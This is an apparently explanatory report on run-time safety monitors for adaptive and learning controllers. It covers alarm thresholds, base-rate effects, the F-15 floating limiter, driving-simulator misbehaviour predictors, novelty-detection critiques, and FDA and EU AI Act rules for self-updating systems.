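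Each response has its own threshold. Suppose that pausing learning does only 0.1 units of harm when it is unnecessary and prevents half the harm when it is needed. Its threshold is 0.1/50.1, or 0.2 percent, so the system should pause learning well before it switches to the fallback. Thresholds also depend on the situation. If an unnecessary switch close to the ground does 10 units of harm instead of 1, the threshold for switching rises from 1 percent to 9 percent. M includes only the harm that the response can prevent, so a fallback that would save the aircraft half the time has a threshold of 2 percent, not 1.

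### Why a score is seldom a probability of danger

The formula requires the probability that an input with a given score is dangerous, which most monitors do not supply. An SVDD score is a distance, and a conformal p-value is the probability that a nominal input scores at least that high. Because dangerous inputs are rare, the p-value can be very different from the probability of danger.

Suppose a detector flags 90 percent of dangerous frames and 5 percent of safe ones, and 1 frame in 10,000 is dangerous. Among a million frames, it flags 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 50,000 safe ones. The probability of danger after an alarm is therefore 0.18 percent, which is below a 1 percent threshold for switching to the fallback. If the aircraft has just been hit and 1 frame in 100 is dangerous, the probability after an alarm is 15 percent, and the system should switch.

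Fixing the first case requires either a detector with far fewer false alarms or more evidence than one frame can give. Raising the odds of danger from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 means multiplying them by about 100. An alarm multiplies them by 0.9/0.05 = 18, and even catching every dangerous frame would raise that factor only to 20.

The starting figure of 1 in 10,000 is also a guess in most applications, and it changes as the learner changes. Engineers can calibrate scores against recorded failures, but they have few such records and none of unforeseen failures. A practical alternative is to start from the number of false alarms per hour that operators can tolerate, set the threshold to produce that rate on recordings of normal operation, and reserve disruptive responses for alarms supported by further evidence.

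### Duration and degree of novelty

Waiting is the simplest way to collect more evidence, and the filter in front of the F-15's first learner uses both how long novelty lasts and how strong it is. *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* acknowledges that it may take some time to tell that a disturbance is temporary, yet extreme readings call for a fast response.

A rule that uses both could work as follows:

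- *Slight novelty for a few frames* is probably noise. The system holds the data back and logs them.
- *Slight novelty for several seconds* suggests a new flight condition or minor damage. The system lets the learner train on the data.
- *Strong novelty for a few frames* could be a glitch or the start of a failure. The system holds the data back and limits the learner's output at once.
- *Strong novelty for several seconds* is probably a failure. The learner trains on the data, and the fallback stands ready.

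This rule depends on a score that keeps rising with distance, but the SVDD score levels off a short distance outside the boundary. The rule would also let through data from a sensor that has permanently failed, so the system still needs to check the sensors against each other.

### Five alarms in a row

Suppose a detector checks 20 frames a second and gives a false alarm on 5 percent of nominal frames. If the system responds only after five successive alarms, its response is delayed by a quarter of a second. If the frames were independent, the probability of five false alarms in a row would be 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million, and the system would respond to false alarms less than once every 40 hours on average.

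But neighbouring frames are correlated. Suppose a false alarm in one frame has an 80 percent chance of recurring in the next. The probability of false alarms in five consecutive frames is then 0.05 × 0.8⁴, or about 2 percent. In an hour, the detector would produce about 720 runs of false alarms, and nearly 300 of them would last long enough to trigger a response.

A longer wait helps only gradually, since each extra frame removes only a fifth of the remaining runs. Reducing needless responses to one an hour would take 31 successive alarms, or more than a second and a half. Engineers should therefore run the complete rule on long recordings of nominal operation and count how often it responds, rather than multiply per-frame rates. Combining monitors that fail for different reasons may also work better than requiring more alarms from the same monitor.

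Persistence rules also cause misses. If the detector has an independent 90 percent chance of catching each dangerous frame, it catches all of the first five only 59 percent of the time, and one missed frame resets the count. Requiring only four alarms out of five raises the chance of responding within those five frames to 92 percent, but if frames are independent, it also makes false responses about 100 times as likely.

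### Switching while recovery is still possible

Run-time assurance lets a system use a controller that nobody has fully verified. This controller normally gives the commands. A monitor checks whether the system is inside a safe region, and a verified fallback controller takes over when the system is about to leave it. The safety argument depends on the monitor, the fallback and the switch between controllers, so the unverified controller can change without invalidating the argument.

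The argument holds only if the switch happens while the fallback can still recover. The edge of the safe region therefore has to lie well inside the point where harm begins, and its position depends on how fast things are moving. Take an aircraft descending at 50 metres per second, with a fallback that needs 0.6 seconds to take over and can then slow the descent by 20 metres per second every second. If the learner does not steepen the dive in the meantime, the aircraft loses

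50 × 0.6 + 50² / (2 × 20) = 30 + 62.5 = 92.5 metres.

At 20 metres per second it loses only 22 metres. A fixed alarm at a height of 60 metres would come too late in the first case and needlessly early in the second.

*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues) describes how NASA's engineers ran into this problem on the F-15 simulator. They worried most about a hardover, in which a faulty command quickly drives a control surface to one side and keeps it there. When they simulated one in pitch, the monitor disengaged the learner at 6 g, as designed, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a similar test in roll, the monitor never acted because the sideways acceleration stayed below the limit.

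The fallback must also be able to control the system in its present state. A conventional controller verified on an intact aircraft may be unable to fly a badly damaged one, in which case switching to it makes matters worse. Monitoring cannot fix this, so engineers have to verify the fallback under the kinds of damage the learner is meant to handle.

### The limits NASA set

The learner ran on a single research computer with no backup. The control laws that used its output, and the monitors that checked it, ran on the aircraft's four-channel flight computers. This let NASA treat the learner as experimental software while keeping the decision to disengage it in more trustworthy hardware.

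One monitor checked the flight condition. The learner could operate only between 15,000 and 35,000 feet, between Mach 0.55 and 0.95, and at angles of attack from −4 to 12 degrees. One set of limits capped roll rate at 75 degrees per second and another at 300. If any value went out of range, the aircraft returned to its conventional control laws. This monitor acted too late in the simulated hardover.

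Larson and colleagues therefore describe a second monitor, the floating limiter, which checks the learner's commands before the aircraft has time to respond to them:

1. The limiter keeps a window around the current command. Inside the window, the command may change as fast as the control surfaces can move.
2. The window follows the command, but slowly.
3. If the command keeps moving in one direction, it reaches the edge of the window, and the limiter holds it to the window's speed. A timer starts, and the learner receives a signal to stop learning.
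4. If this lasts for 0.10 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, the conventional control laws take over. A command beyond a fixed outer limit causes the same switch immediately.

The design limits the output, pauses learning, and then switches to the fallback, in order of increasing severity. It can wait because little harm can occur in the meantime. In one pitch setting, the window moved by 50 degrees per second squared each second, so a runaway command could go only 5 degrees per second squared beyond the edge in 0.10 seconds, against an outer limit of 300. The floating limiter reduced the peak of the simulated pitch hardover from 10.5 g to about 2.3 g.

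The engineers tuned the limiter to meet several requirements. The pilot required that the aircraft depart from steady flight by no more than 2 g vertically and 0.5 g sideways after a disengagement. Structural loads had to stay below 80 percent of the design limit. To check the loads, the team simulated the planned manoeuvres repeatedly, inserting a hardover half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. In one case, the load on the forward fuselage exceeded 200 percent of the design limit without the floating limiter and stayed well below 80 percent with it.

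The limiter's weakness was that its settings depended on knowing which failure had occurred. It had to be strict on a healthy aircraft, where the learner should do little, and looser after a failure, when large corrections are legitimate. The engineers gave it one setting for normal flight, another for the three seconds after a failure and a third for the time after that, with different values for different failures. This worked because they had chosen the simulated failures and the active one was already specified in the software. After real damage, something would have to recognise the failure before the limits could be loosened, which is the problem the novelty detector was supposed to solve.

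### How often the safeguards acted

*Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, reports on the 2006 flights, in which the learner adapted in real time and its output reached the controls. The floating limiter caused no nuisance disengagements in normal flying, but it disengaged the system in "a few instances" of aggressive flying. Bosworth's project slides, *F-15 IFCS*, likewise attribute the only safety disengagements to very aggressive pilot inputs. Neither source gives the number of disengagements or the hours flown, so a disengagement rate can't be calculated from them.

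These disengagements look like false alarms, since both accounts attribute them to the pilot's flying and neither mentions a runaway learner. The flights therefore tested whether the limiter would let a working learner keep running. The evidence that it can stop a hardover comes from simulation. The limiter was sometimes too sensitive there as well, occasionally disengaging the learner within a few frames of engagement when the failures were largest. Larson and colleagues avoided this by replaying recorded inputs from human pilots, which compensated for the failure better than the scripted inputs did.

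The team also prepared for the switch itself. Pilots deliberately disengaged the system during hard turns and rolls, and the jolts were mild. In formation tests they flew two aircraft widths apart, farther than usual, to leave room for an unexpected disengagement. Engineers in the control room watched the same limits, and the pilot had three ways to turn the learner off.

The fallback was probably easier in these tests than it would be in service. Bomben and colleagues ruled out freezing the stabilator more than 4 degrees from its normal position, partly because a sudden return to "the baseline aircraft" would have caused too large a jolt. This wording suggests that disengaging also ended the simulated failure, in which case the conventional control laws took over a healthy aircraft. After real damage, they would have to control an aircraft whose stabilator was still jammed.

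### A threshold that stopped useful learning

The F-15's learner also had thresholds on its inputs. The engineers gave these inputs dead zones, ranges in which the learner ignored errors, so that it would not react to every small one. They flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in the simulator with a healthy aircraft and set each dead zone at 120 percent of the errors they saw.

In flight with a frozen stabilator, this sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes describe a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections fell out of step with the aircraft's motion and helped sustain the oscillation. The learner could have helped to correct the problem, but the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, so it did not adapt to them. In a model of the aircraft, increasing one of the learner's roll parameters restored the normal response. The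 learner had meanwhile adapted in pitch but not in roll, and one of its pitch corrections was the main cause of the unusual roll response.

Burken, Hanson and colleagues conclude in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that dead zones sized for a healthy aircraft may not suit a damaged one. In formation flight with the stabilator frozen at its normal position, pilots gave fine corrections an average rating of 4 with the learner off and 5, which is worse, with it on, though there were few ratings. The redesigned learner had one dead zone per axis instead of one per input, so that its parameters adapted together. It performed significantly better in flight, but the team had also changed its inputs, its learning rule and the yaw controller, so the improvement can't be attributed to the dead zones alone.

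Bosworth and Williams-Hayes recommend smaller dead zones but warn that the learner must not become too sensitive. The same trade-off applies to any filter in front of a learner. If engineers set the filter using only nominal data, they know how often it will admit harmless noise, but not how much it will block that the learner needs after a failure.

### A learning controller on a business jet

*Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes a more recent experiment on a Cessna Citation II, whose controller started without a model of the aircraft and learned in flight how it responded. In the early trials, the controller made test movements of the elevator for 20 seconds, built a model from the response, and only then began to track commands. This procedure is itself a safeguard, because the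 learner isn't allowed to follow commands until it has data.

The paper lists 36 trials in November 2022, August 2023 and December 2023, and marks 7 as not meeting the design specifications. Four of those 7 were among the first 8 trials, one was in the next 13 and two were in the last 15. In two of the early ones, the learner's model had the wrong sign for the elevator's effect. A functional invariant could have caught this at the end of the 20 seconds, because the direction in which an elevator pitches an intact aircraft in normal flight is known beforehand.

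Both December failures occurred when the crew extended the flaps to 40 degrees and retracted them while the controller was learning. Trials in which the flaps went only to 15 degrees and back succeeded. Konatala and colleagues used flap and landing gear changes to test indirectly whether the controller could adapt to a failure. They did not test engine failures or the controller's response to turbulence.

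During the flights, engineers watched the controller's data live on a separate computer. The paper describes no automatic fallback like the F-15's, so people apparently had to respond to any alarm. That may be enough for short trials at around 3,000 metres with a crew expecting trouble. Close to the ground, the crew would have much less time to react if the learner had the elevator's effect backwards.

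## Measuring whether the monitor catches unsafe behaviour

Dangerous events are rare in most tests of monitors, as they apparently were in the F-15 flights, so researchers often measure something easier, such as whether the monitor detects unfamiliar inputs. A monitor can detect unfamiliar inputs perfectly and still fail to prevent accidents.

### Novel inputs, wrong outputs and unsafe systems

An alarm can be right or wrong about three different things:

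- *The input is novel.* Fog appears in front of a car whose training images were all clear.
- *The model's output is wrong.* The car's pedestrian detector overlooks somebody.
- *The whole system becomes unsafe.* The person it overlooked is in the road, and the car does not brake.

Fog does not always make the detector miss people, and missing a person on the pavement does not always put anyone in danger. Errors also differ in severity. Misreading a "speed limit 30" sign as a 20 is much less dangerous than mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

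Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, show how novelty and error come apart. One of their examples is a frozen network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, such as cats and trucks. It classified 93.7 percent of the original test images correctly, 80.4 percent after mild brightening, 55.2 percent after stronger brightening and 37.9 percent at the highest level. No obvious point on this scale marks where "novel" begins. If engineers choose the 55.2 percent level and test 10,000 originals along with their brightened copies, they get this table:

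| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input (original) | 9,370 | 630 |
| Novel input (brightened) | 5,520 | 4,480 |

A perfect novelty detector would reject every image in the bottom row. It would catch 4,480 of the 5,110 errors, or 88 percent, and miss the other 630. It would also reject 5,520 correct answers, so more than half of its alarms would be unnecessary even though every flagged image was novel.

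Adaptive software can have cases in all four cells. A damaged aircraft that the learner has adapted to belongs at the bottom left, because the input is novel but the learner handles it well. Ordinary cruise flight after a bad update belongs at the top right, since the learner now mishandles a familiar input. The number of cases in that cell can grow overnight without any change in the inputs.

Guérin and colleagues repeated the comparison with 27 collections of unfamiliar or altered images and two types of network. They used the known labels to simulate a perfect novelty detector. When the novel images showed classes the network had never learned, the detector still missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors in most cases, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed more when the novel images were altered versions of familiar ones.

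They also compared six real monitors, and the rankings depended on whether the task was to catch errors or to recognise novelty. Outside-the-Box, which accepts an input only if the network's activations fall inside boxes drawn around those of the training examples, caught the largest share of errors but did not have this lead in recognising novelty. Engineers who choose a monitor by its novelty score could therefore pick one that catches fewer errors.

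One easy improvement is to fit the monitor without the training examples that the network gets wrong. For one network these were only 127 of 50,000, but they tended to be outliers that stretched the boxes. Without such examples, Outside-the-Box caught 77 percent of errors on average instead of 75, with almost no loss of precision.

Some advice on testing still treats detecting novel inputs and detecting wrong predictions as the same task. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues suggest that testing whether a monitor flags synthetically altered data may be enough to check a monitor of correctness. That test shows whether the monitor can tell novel inputs from familiar ones (the rows of the table), but not whether it can tell wrong predictions from right ones (the columns). *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose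 thresholds, instead defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whether or not the input is novel.

### A test procedure

1. Define the unsafe event precisely enough for a program to record it, such as "the car touches anything except the road". Functional invariants are a good source of definitions.
2. Collect or simulate episodes that contain the event, along with long stretches of normal operation. Keep any episodes used to tune the monitor out of the test.
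3. Fix the threshold and the rest of the alarm rule before looking at the test results.
4. Decide how early an alarm has to come. If the fallback needs two seconds, an alarm one second before a crash is a miss. There should also be an earliest time, because otherwise a monitor that is always sounding would get credit for every crash.
5. Report the share of unsafe events missed, the number of false alarms per hour of normal operation, and the warning times.
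6. Run the same episodes with the monitor's responses switched on and switched off, and compare both the accidents and the work done.

Step 3 is easy to neglect. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors and gave most of them the threshold that best balanced precision and errors caught. This makes the comparison fairer, and they say that they did not study how to choose thresholds. But nobody could know the best threshold in service, so a monitor would probably do worse there.

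### Predicting crashes in a driving simulator

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019; presented at a conference in 2020) describes one of the best-known experiments of this kind. Its tool, SelfOracle, trains an autoencoder on camera images from sunny laps and raises an alarm when the autoencoder reconstructs a new image badly. The experiment tested SelfOracle with three frozen driving networks on three tracks in eight conditions: sun, a day-and-night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the cycle combined with each kind of bad weather. In each of the 72 resulting simulations, the car drove two laps, and the simulator recorded every time it hit something or left the road.

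The team scored the recordings afterwards, in windows of 30 frames, or about three seconds. To count as a catch, an alarm had to fall in the window that ended 50 frames before the crash, which left more than four seconds to react. They set the threshold from sunny driving alone, by fitting a curve to the reconstruction errors and choosing the value that 5 percent, or 1 percent, of sunny frames should exceed. These are the results for the autoencoder that caught the most failures at the 5 percent setting:

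| Setting | Failures predicted | False alarms in changed conditions | False alarms in sun | Alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 405 of 526 (77%) | 11.9% of safe windows | 4.6% | 28% |
| 1 percent | 294 of 526 (56%) | 5.2% | 0.2% | 32% |

The paper's introduction reports the 77 percent alongside a false-alarm rate of 1 percent in nominal driving, but the detailed results give 4.6 percent at that setting. An hour contains about 1,200 three-second windows, so at 4.6 percent a driver would get roughly 55 false alarms an hour on a sunny day, compared with two or three at the stricter setting.

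The test has to include the threshold, as a second model in the study shows. This model predicted each image from the previous ones, and the area under its ROC curve was 0.915, almost the same as the autoencoder's 0.924. With its threshold set in the same way at 5 percent, it predicted only 50 of 513 failures, or 10 percent. A large area under the curve shows that a good threshold exists, but engineers who have only nominal data may not find it.

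Stocco and Calzana report that SelfOracle could predict failures up to six seconds ahead almost as well as at shorter notice. They advise caution because the bad weather on their tracks built up smoothly by design. A detector that responds to heavy rain will raise an alarm long before a crash in heavy rain, even if it has no information about the crash. A better test would compare rainy stretches that ended in a crash with equally rainy stretches that did not.

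*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) identifies the main criticism of SelfOracle, which is that it uses nothing from inside the driving network and is connected to that network only by their shared training set. The study compares SelfOracle with measures of the driving network's uncertainty and with ThirdEye, a monitor that does use information from inside the network.

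### A monitor that learns from its false alarms

In *Towards Anomaly Detectors that Learn Continuously*, Stocco and Tonella updated the monitor but kept the driving network frozen. They collected frames on which the SelfOracle autoencoder had raised an alarm even though the driving network was confident or the car was close to the middle of the road. They treated these frames as likely false alarms and retrained the autoencoder on them.

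The false-alarm rate fell from 5.12 to 0.09 percent in sunny driving and from 13.48 to 1.05 percent in light rain. But the retraining frames and the test runs apparently came from the same track, so the autoencoder may have partly memorised the scenery.

Stocco and Tonella acknowledge that retraining could also teach the monitor to accept dangerous inputs if the driving network seems to do well on them. Such inputs belong in the cell for novel inputs and wrong answers, where the monitor is needed most. Stocco and Tonella did not see this happen. The car failed twice in the light rain, and the monitor detected both failures before and after retraining.

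### Running the system with and without the monitor

Scoring recordings shows whether an alarm sounded, but not whether it would have prevented the crash. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that compare whole systems:

- *safety gain* = safety with the monitor − safety without it
- *residual hazard* = safety with a perfect model − safety with the monitor
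- *availability cost* = work done without the monitor − work done with it

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system, so engineers can also work out what share of the hazard the monitor removed.

The team simulated a car on a city street with a frozen pedestrian detector and automatic emergency braking. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. The monitor stopped the car if the camera image lost too much contrast or if detected objects appeared implausibly suddenly. The team ran the scene 53 times with different image faults, such as smoke and sun flare, and scored the same monitor in two ways:

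| Scored by | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector's errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught 76 percent of the detector's errors and wrongly flagged only 6.5 percent of frames. It prevented half the car's accidents but cut driving time by 80 percent. The loss of driving time was much larger than the false alarm rate because each run lasted up to 220 frames and a single alarm ended it, so one false alarm early in a run was enough to lose the rest.

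The simulation overstates both the disruption from false alarms and the benefit of the monitor. A real car could drive on after a false alarm, but it could not stop within one frame as the simulated car did. The accident figures also rest on few cases. Accidents occurred in about eight runs (15 percent), and the monitor prevented about four of them. Even if those eight were a random sample, the true share prevented could be anywhere between 16 and 84 percent.

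In another of their examples, false alarms reduced safety itself. A drone that has lost its position looks for a safe place to land, and a monitor rejects candidate sites that seem to contain roads or buildings. The monitor removed about 80 percent of the hazard when scored on the individual candidates, but only about a third when scored on where the drone would finally land. Rejecting a good site can leave the drone with no safe option, in which case it stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is.

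*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the same three measures to another driving monitor.

### Whether novelty detectors detect novelty

Guérin's group showed that even perfect novelty detection would not be enough. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that many popular detectors do not detect novelty at all. They mainly criticise methods that score inputs using a classifier trained only on known classes. Some of these methods measure how far the input's features (the activations of a late layer) lie from those of the training data. Others measure how unsure the classifier is about which known class to choose. Neither is the same as testing whether the input comes from a different distribution.

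A network trained to recognise only aeroplanes, cats and trucks was then shown dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, so the features it computed for the two overlapped almost completely. A Mahalanobis distance on those features separated dogs from the three training classes with an area under the ROC curve of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

Uncertainty also often failed to separate novel images from familiar ones. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with uncertainty thresholds that accepted 95 percent of familiar images. On average, the thresholds also accepted more than 60 percent of novel images. They wrongly rejected some familiar photographs that contained several objects, because the networks were unsure when more than one label was correct.

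Supporters of these methods could reply that better versions would solve the problem, and Li and colleagues examine several:

- *Use a larger network with more training data.* This helps, but even a very large network left an error of more than 5 percent on novel classes similar to the familiar ones.
- *Measure uncertainty about the network's parameters, for instance with an ensemble.* That uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though novel inputs still exist.
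- *Add an "anything else" class.* A network whose extra class contained cups and skyscrapers recognised bottles and cans as novel, but not hamsters and mice.
- *Train the network to be unsure about a set of outliers.* This improved detection on most tests but lowered accuracy by over 10 percent on altered images of familiar classes.
- *Use a density model.* The density of familiar data at a point does not show how likely that point is under some other distribution, and a detector needs to compare the two.

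The argument is convincing for classifiers with few classes, but the evidence does not fully support one claim. Li and colleagues call the remaining 5 percent "irreducible" because a classifier trained on both familiar and novel features could not remove it, but that classifier was linear, and a more flexible one might have done better. Part of the criticism also does not apply to the F-15's detector, because its boundary enclosed raw measurements rather than features that a classifier had selected.

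The two critiques disagree about what a monitor is for. Suppose a network is unsure about a familiar photograph of a desk with several objects on it, and the monitor flags it. Li and colleagues would call the flag a mistake because the photograph is not novel, while Guérin and colleagues would call it correct if the network's answer is wrong. An uncertainty score can therefore be a poor sign of novelty but a useful sign of error. Guérin and colleagues add that most novelty detectors can serve as error detectors without modification, provided researchers test them on errors. Both critiques count it as a miss when a network confidently calls an aeroplane a cat and the monitor does not flag it.

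Li and colleagues also recommend deciding whether a model should flag a change or cope with it. A hospital would usually prefer a model that can read images from a new scanner to one that rejects them all.

### Why most alarms are false when danger is rare

Suppose one scene in 1,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 90 percent of dangerous scenes and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones. In 100,000 scenes, the results are:

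| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| No alarm | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms (1.8 percent) are real. If each scene lasts three seconds, the monitor raises a false alarm about once a minute and a real one about once an hour. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than 0.09 percent of safe scenes.

In general, where d is the share of dangerous scenes, c the share of them that the monitor catches and f the share of safe scenes that it flags:

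share of alarms that are real = d × c / (d × c + (1 − d) × f)

SelfOracle's results show how much the share of alarms that are real depends on d, the proportion of windows followed by a failure. With the driving network DAVE-2, the monitor predicted 76 percent of failures and flagged 13.4 percent of safe windows. With another network, Chauffeur, it predicted 81 percent of failures and flagged only 9.6 percent of safe windows. Yet the share of alarms that were real fell from 33 to 20 percent, because failures followed only 2.9 percent of Chauffeur's scored windows, compared with 7.9 percent of DAVE-2's.

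The same thing can happen with adaptive software. If the learner improves and dangerous scenes become rarer, a larger share of the alarms will be false, even though the monitor has not changed.

Simulated tests usually contain far more danger than ordinary operation, so the share of alarms that are real in a test does not apply in ordinary use. Across all three driving networks, 28 percent of SelfOracle's alarms were real at the 5 percent setting. If only one window in 1,000 preceded a failure, and the false-alarm rate were the 4.6 percent measured in sunny driving, 1.6 percent of alarms would be real. Engineers should therefore report the catch rate c and the false-alarm rate f separately, and let each operator insert the local value of d, the share of windows that precede a failure.

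### What zero misses permits one to claim

A monitor that has caught every failure in a test may still miss some in service. If its true miss rate is m, the chance that it catches n independent failures in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that a perfect result leaves plausible, at the usual 95 percent confidence, is the m for which that chance is 5 percent:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n when n is large

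| Failures, all caught | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row applies to Stocco and Tonella's experiment. Their retrained monitor caught both failures, but a monitor that misses three failures in four would also catch both in about one test in 16. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that false alarms fell, but almost none about whether the monitor became less sensitive.

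Only failures count towards n, because even a thousand hours of safe driving can't show how often the monitor misses a failure, though they help measure false alarms. The failures must also be independent, so fifty frames from one crash count as a single trial. In the SelfOracle simulations, the car restarted after each crash and drove on, so some of the 526 failures may be repeats at the same bend. If so, they are weaker evidence than 526 independent failures would be.

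The calculation also assumes that failures in service will resemble those in the test. Rain and fog were unfamiliar to SelfOracle, but the researchers had thought of them. A failure that nobody imagined can't be in the simulation, so the test results don't show whether the monitor would catch it. Suppose a monitor has caught all 300 simulated failures, but a tenth of the failures in service are of kinds the test left out. If it misses all of those, its overall miss rate could be almost 11 percent instead of 1 percent.

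Nobody knows the size of that untested share, but failure records from service give a rough estimate. If 6 of 100 recorded failures are each the only one of their kind, the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about 6 percent by a standard estimate. This estimate needs a long record and becomes unreliable when conditions or the software change.

### What frozen models can show about a learner

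The driving networks, pedestrian detector and classifiers in the experiments by Stocco, Guérin and Li's groups did not learn in service. In Stocco and Tonella's study, only the monitor changed. By contrast, in studies described earlier, Schirmer and colleagues monitored classifiers that adapt in use, and Subasri and colleagues retrained a hospital model on past records. The F-15 simulator tests of the novelty detector used a true online learner but covered only two failures, with one run of each.

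Experiments on frozen models can still refute general claims. A learner is a particular network at any given moment, so if novelty is an unreliable sign of error in frozen networks, engineers have no reason to trust it in a learner. But the rates measured on a frozen model may not hold for a learner, because each update produces another network. Guérin and colleagues point out that the ideal monitor depends on which inputs the model gets right, and that another network would probably get different ones right. If a bad update makes a car run off a familiar sunny bend, a monitor that looks only at the images will score the bend the same as before.

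Tests on frozen models also can't show how a monitor affects learning when its false alarms keep useful data out of training. To measure this, engineers could start two copies of the learner from the same version and give them the same series of simulated scenarios. One copy would train on all the data, and the other only on the data the monitor admits. They would compare the two copies' accidents over the whole series, then repeat the experiment with different random seeds to separate the monitor's effect from chance.

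Engineers have to simulate the failures again after each update, because a changed learner would steer the car somewhere that the old recordings do not show. They also have to restart the count of failures caught. To claim a miss rate below 1 percent for every version of a product updated every five hours, they would need 299 independent failures per version, or about one a minute, and the monitor would have to catch them all. That rate may be possible in a simulator but not in a flight-test programme.

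## Showing an approving authority that the checks are adequate

An authority that approves adaptive software cannot examine every later version. It has to judge the maker's procedure for producing those versions as well as the product it has been given. For each monitor, the maker should show:

- the condition that the monitor checks and the hazard behind it
- the evaluation results (unsafe events caught, false alarms per hour and warning time), with the number of independent failures behind them
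- the response to an alarm, with evidence that it works in the time available
- the version of the learner used in the tests

The maker should also list the assumptions that connect this evidence to the safety claim, as in Rushby's form of argument, and mark which ones a monitor checks. The unmonitored assumptions need the most scrutiny, because no monitor will raise an alarm if one is false.

### Change plans for medical devices

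In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A law enacted in December 2022 allows the maker to submit a predetermined change control plan with the device and, once the FDA has authorised both, make the planned changes without applying again.

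FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for AI software should contain. FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025. It is not binding, and makers do not have to use a plan at all. A plan has three parts:

1. *Description of Modifications.* This lists each planned change and the performance expected afterwards. It also states how often updates will happen, whether people or software will install them, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
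2. *Modification Protocol.* This sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update.
3. *Impact Assessment.* This weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination. The GPT-4o update shows why the combined assessment matters.

FDA recommends that a plan contain only a few specific changes that the maker can test, and the changes must stay within the device's intended use. In one of its examples, an intensive-care model sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms as long as sensitivity (the share of real onsets that the model detects) stays within a fixed margin of the original version's. If the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins, the maker cannot claim this ability under the plan, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. In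 another example, a maker retrains ventilator software as planned but has to use a different reference standard, the method for deciding which answers are correct. That change also falls outside the plan.

The protocol should compare each new version with both the original and the version before it, as an update acceptance test should. The law applies a similar principle to devices that FDA clears because they are equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change plan, the comparison must use the version from before any changes under the plan. A changed version can be used for this comparison only after FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

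The maker must promise in the plan that if a new version fails its tests and the failure cannot be resolved, it will record the failure and withhold the change. The guidance allows another test if the cause is unrelated to the plan. A corrupted test file would be a good reason to retest, but repeated attempts give bad versions more chances to pass. FDA asks makers how they will prevent bias when they reuse test data.

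The guidance gives drift as an example of a trigger for retraining. A plan that uses this trigger should require a diagnosis before any retraining.

### What FDA expects after release

The FDA expects makers to monitor safety and effectiveness as they release changes. It asks whether they have a plan for monitoring performance in real use and, if not, why they do not need one. It also asks how they will notice changes in particular groups of patients, how often they will check, and whether they have criteria for restoring an earlier version.

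The guidance sets no minimum detection rate and no maximum delay. A maker could answer "every month" without knowing whether a monthly check is likely to detect a serious decline.

The guidance nominally covers devices that update themselves, a process it calls "continuous learning". StarFish Medical, a medical device developer, describes the 2025 edition as covering them too. FDA says it will consider plans for automatic updates, but warns that such updates add complexity and suggests guardrails that define how far they may go. In *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of an FDA webinar for industry, agency staff particularly encourage makers who plan automatic updates to consult FDA before applying.

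All six example devices in the 2024 guidance are hypothetical, and the manufacturer makes the change in each. The guidance therefore shows that FDA is willing to consider a device that learns in service, but not that it has authorised one. Such a device would need software to run the protocol's tests and reject failing versions before each update took effect. It would also need correct labels in time for those tests.

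### The European Union's AI Act

Most of the AI Act's technical duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation of 8 July 2026, amended the Act. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), it moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. As of October 2026, these duties do not yet apply.

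Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes a provision on high-risk systems that continue to learn. Their makers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of what the Act calls feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also take appropriate measures against any that remain.

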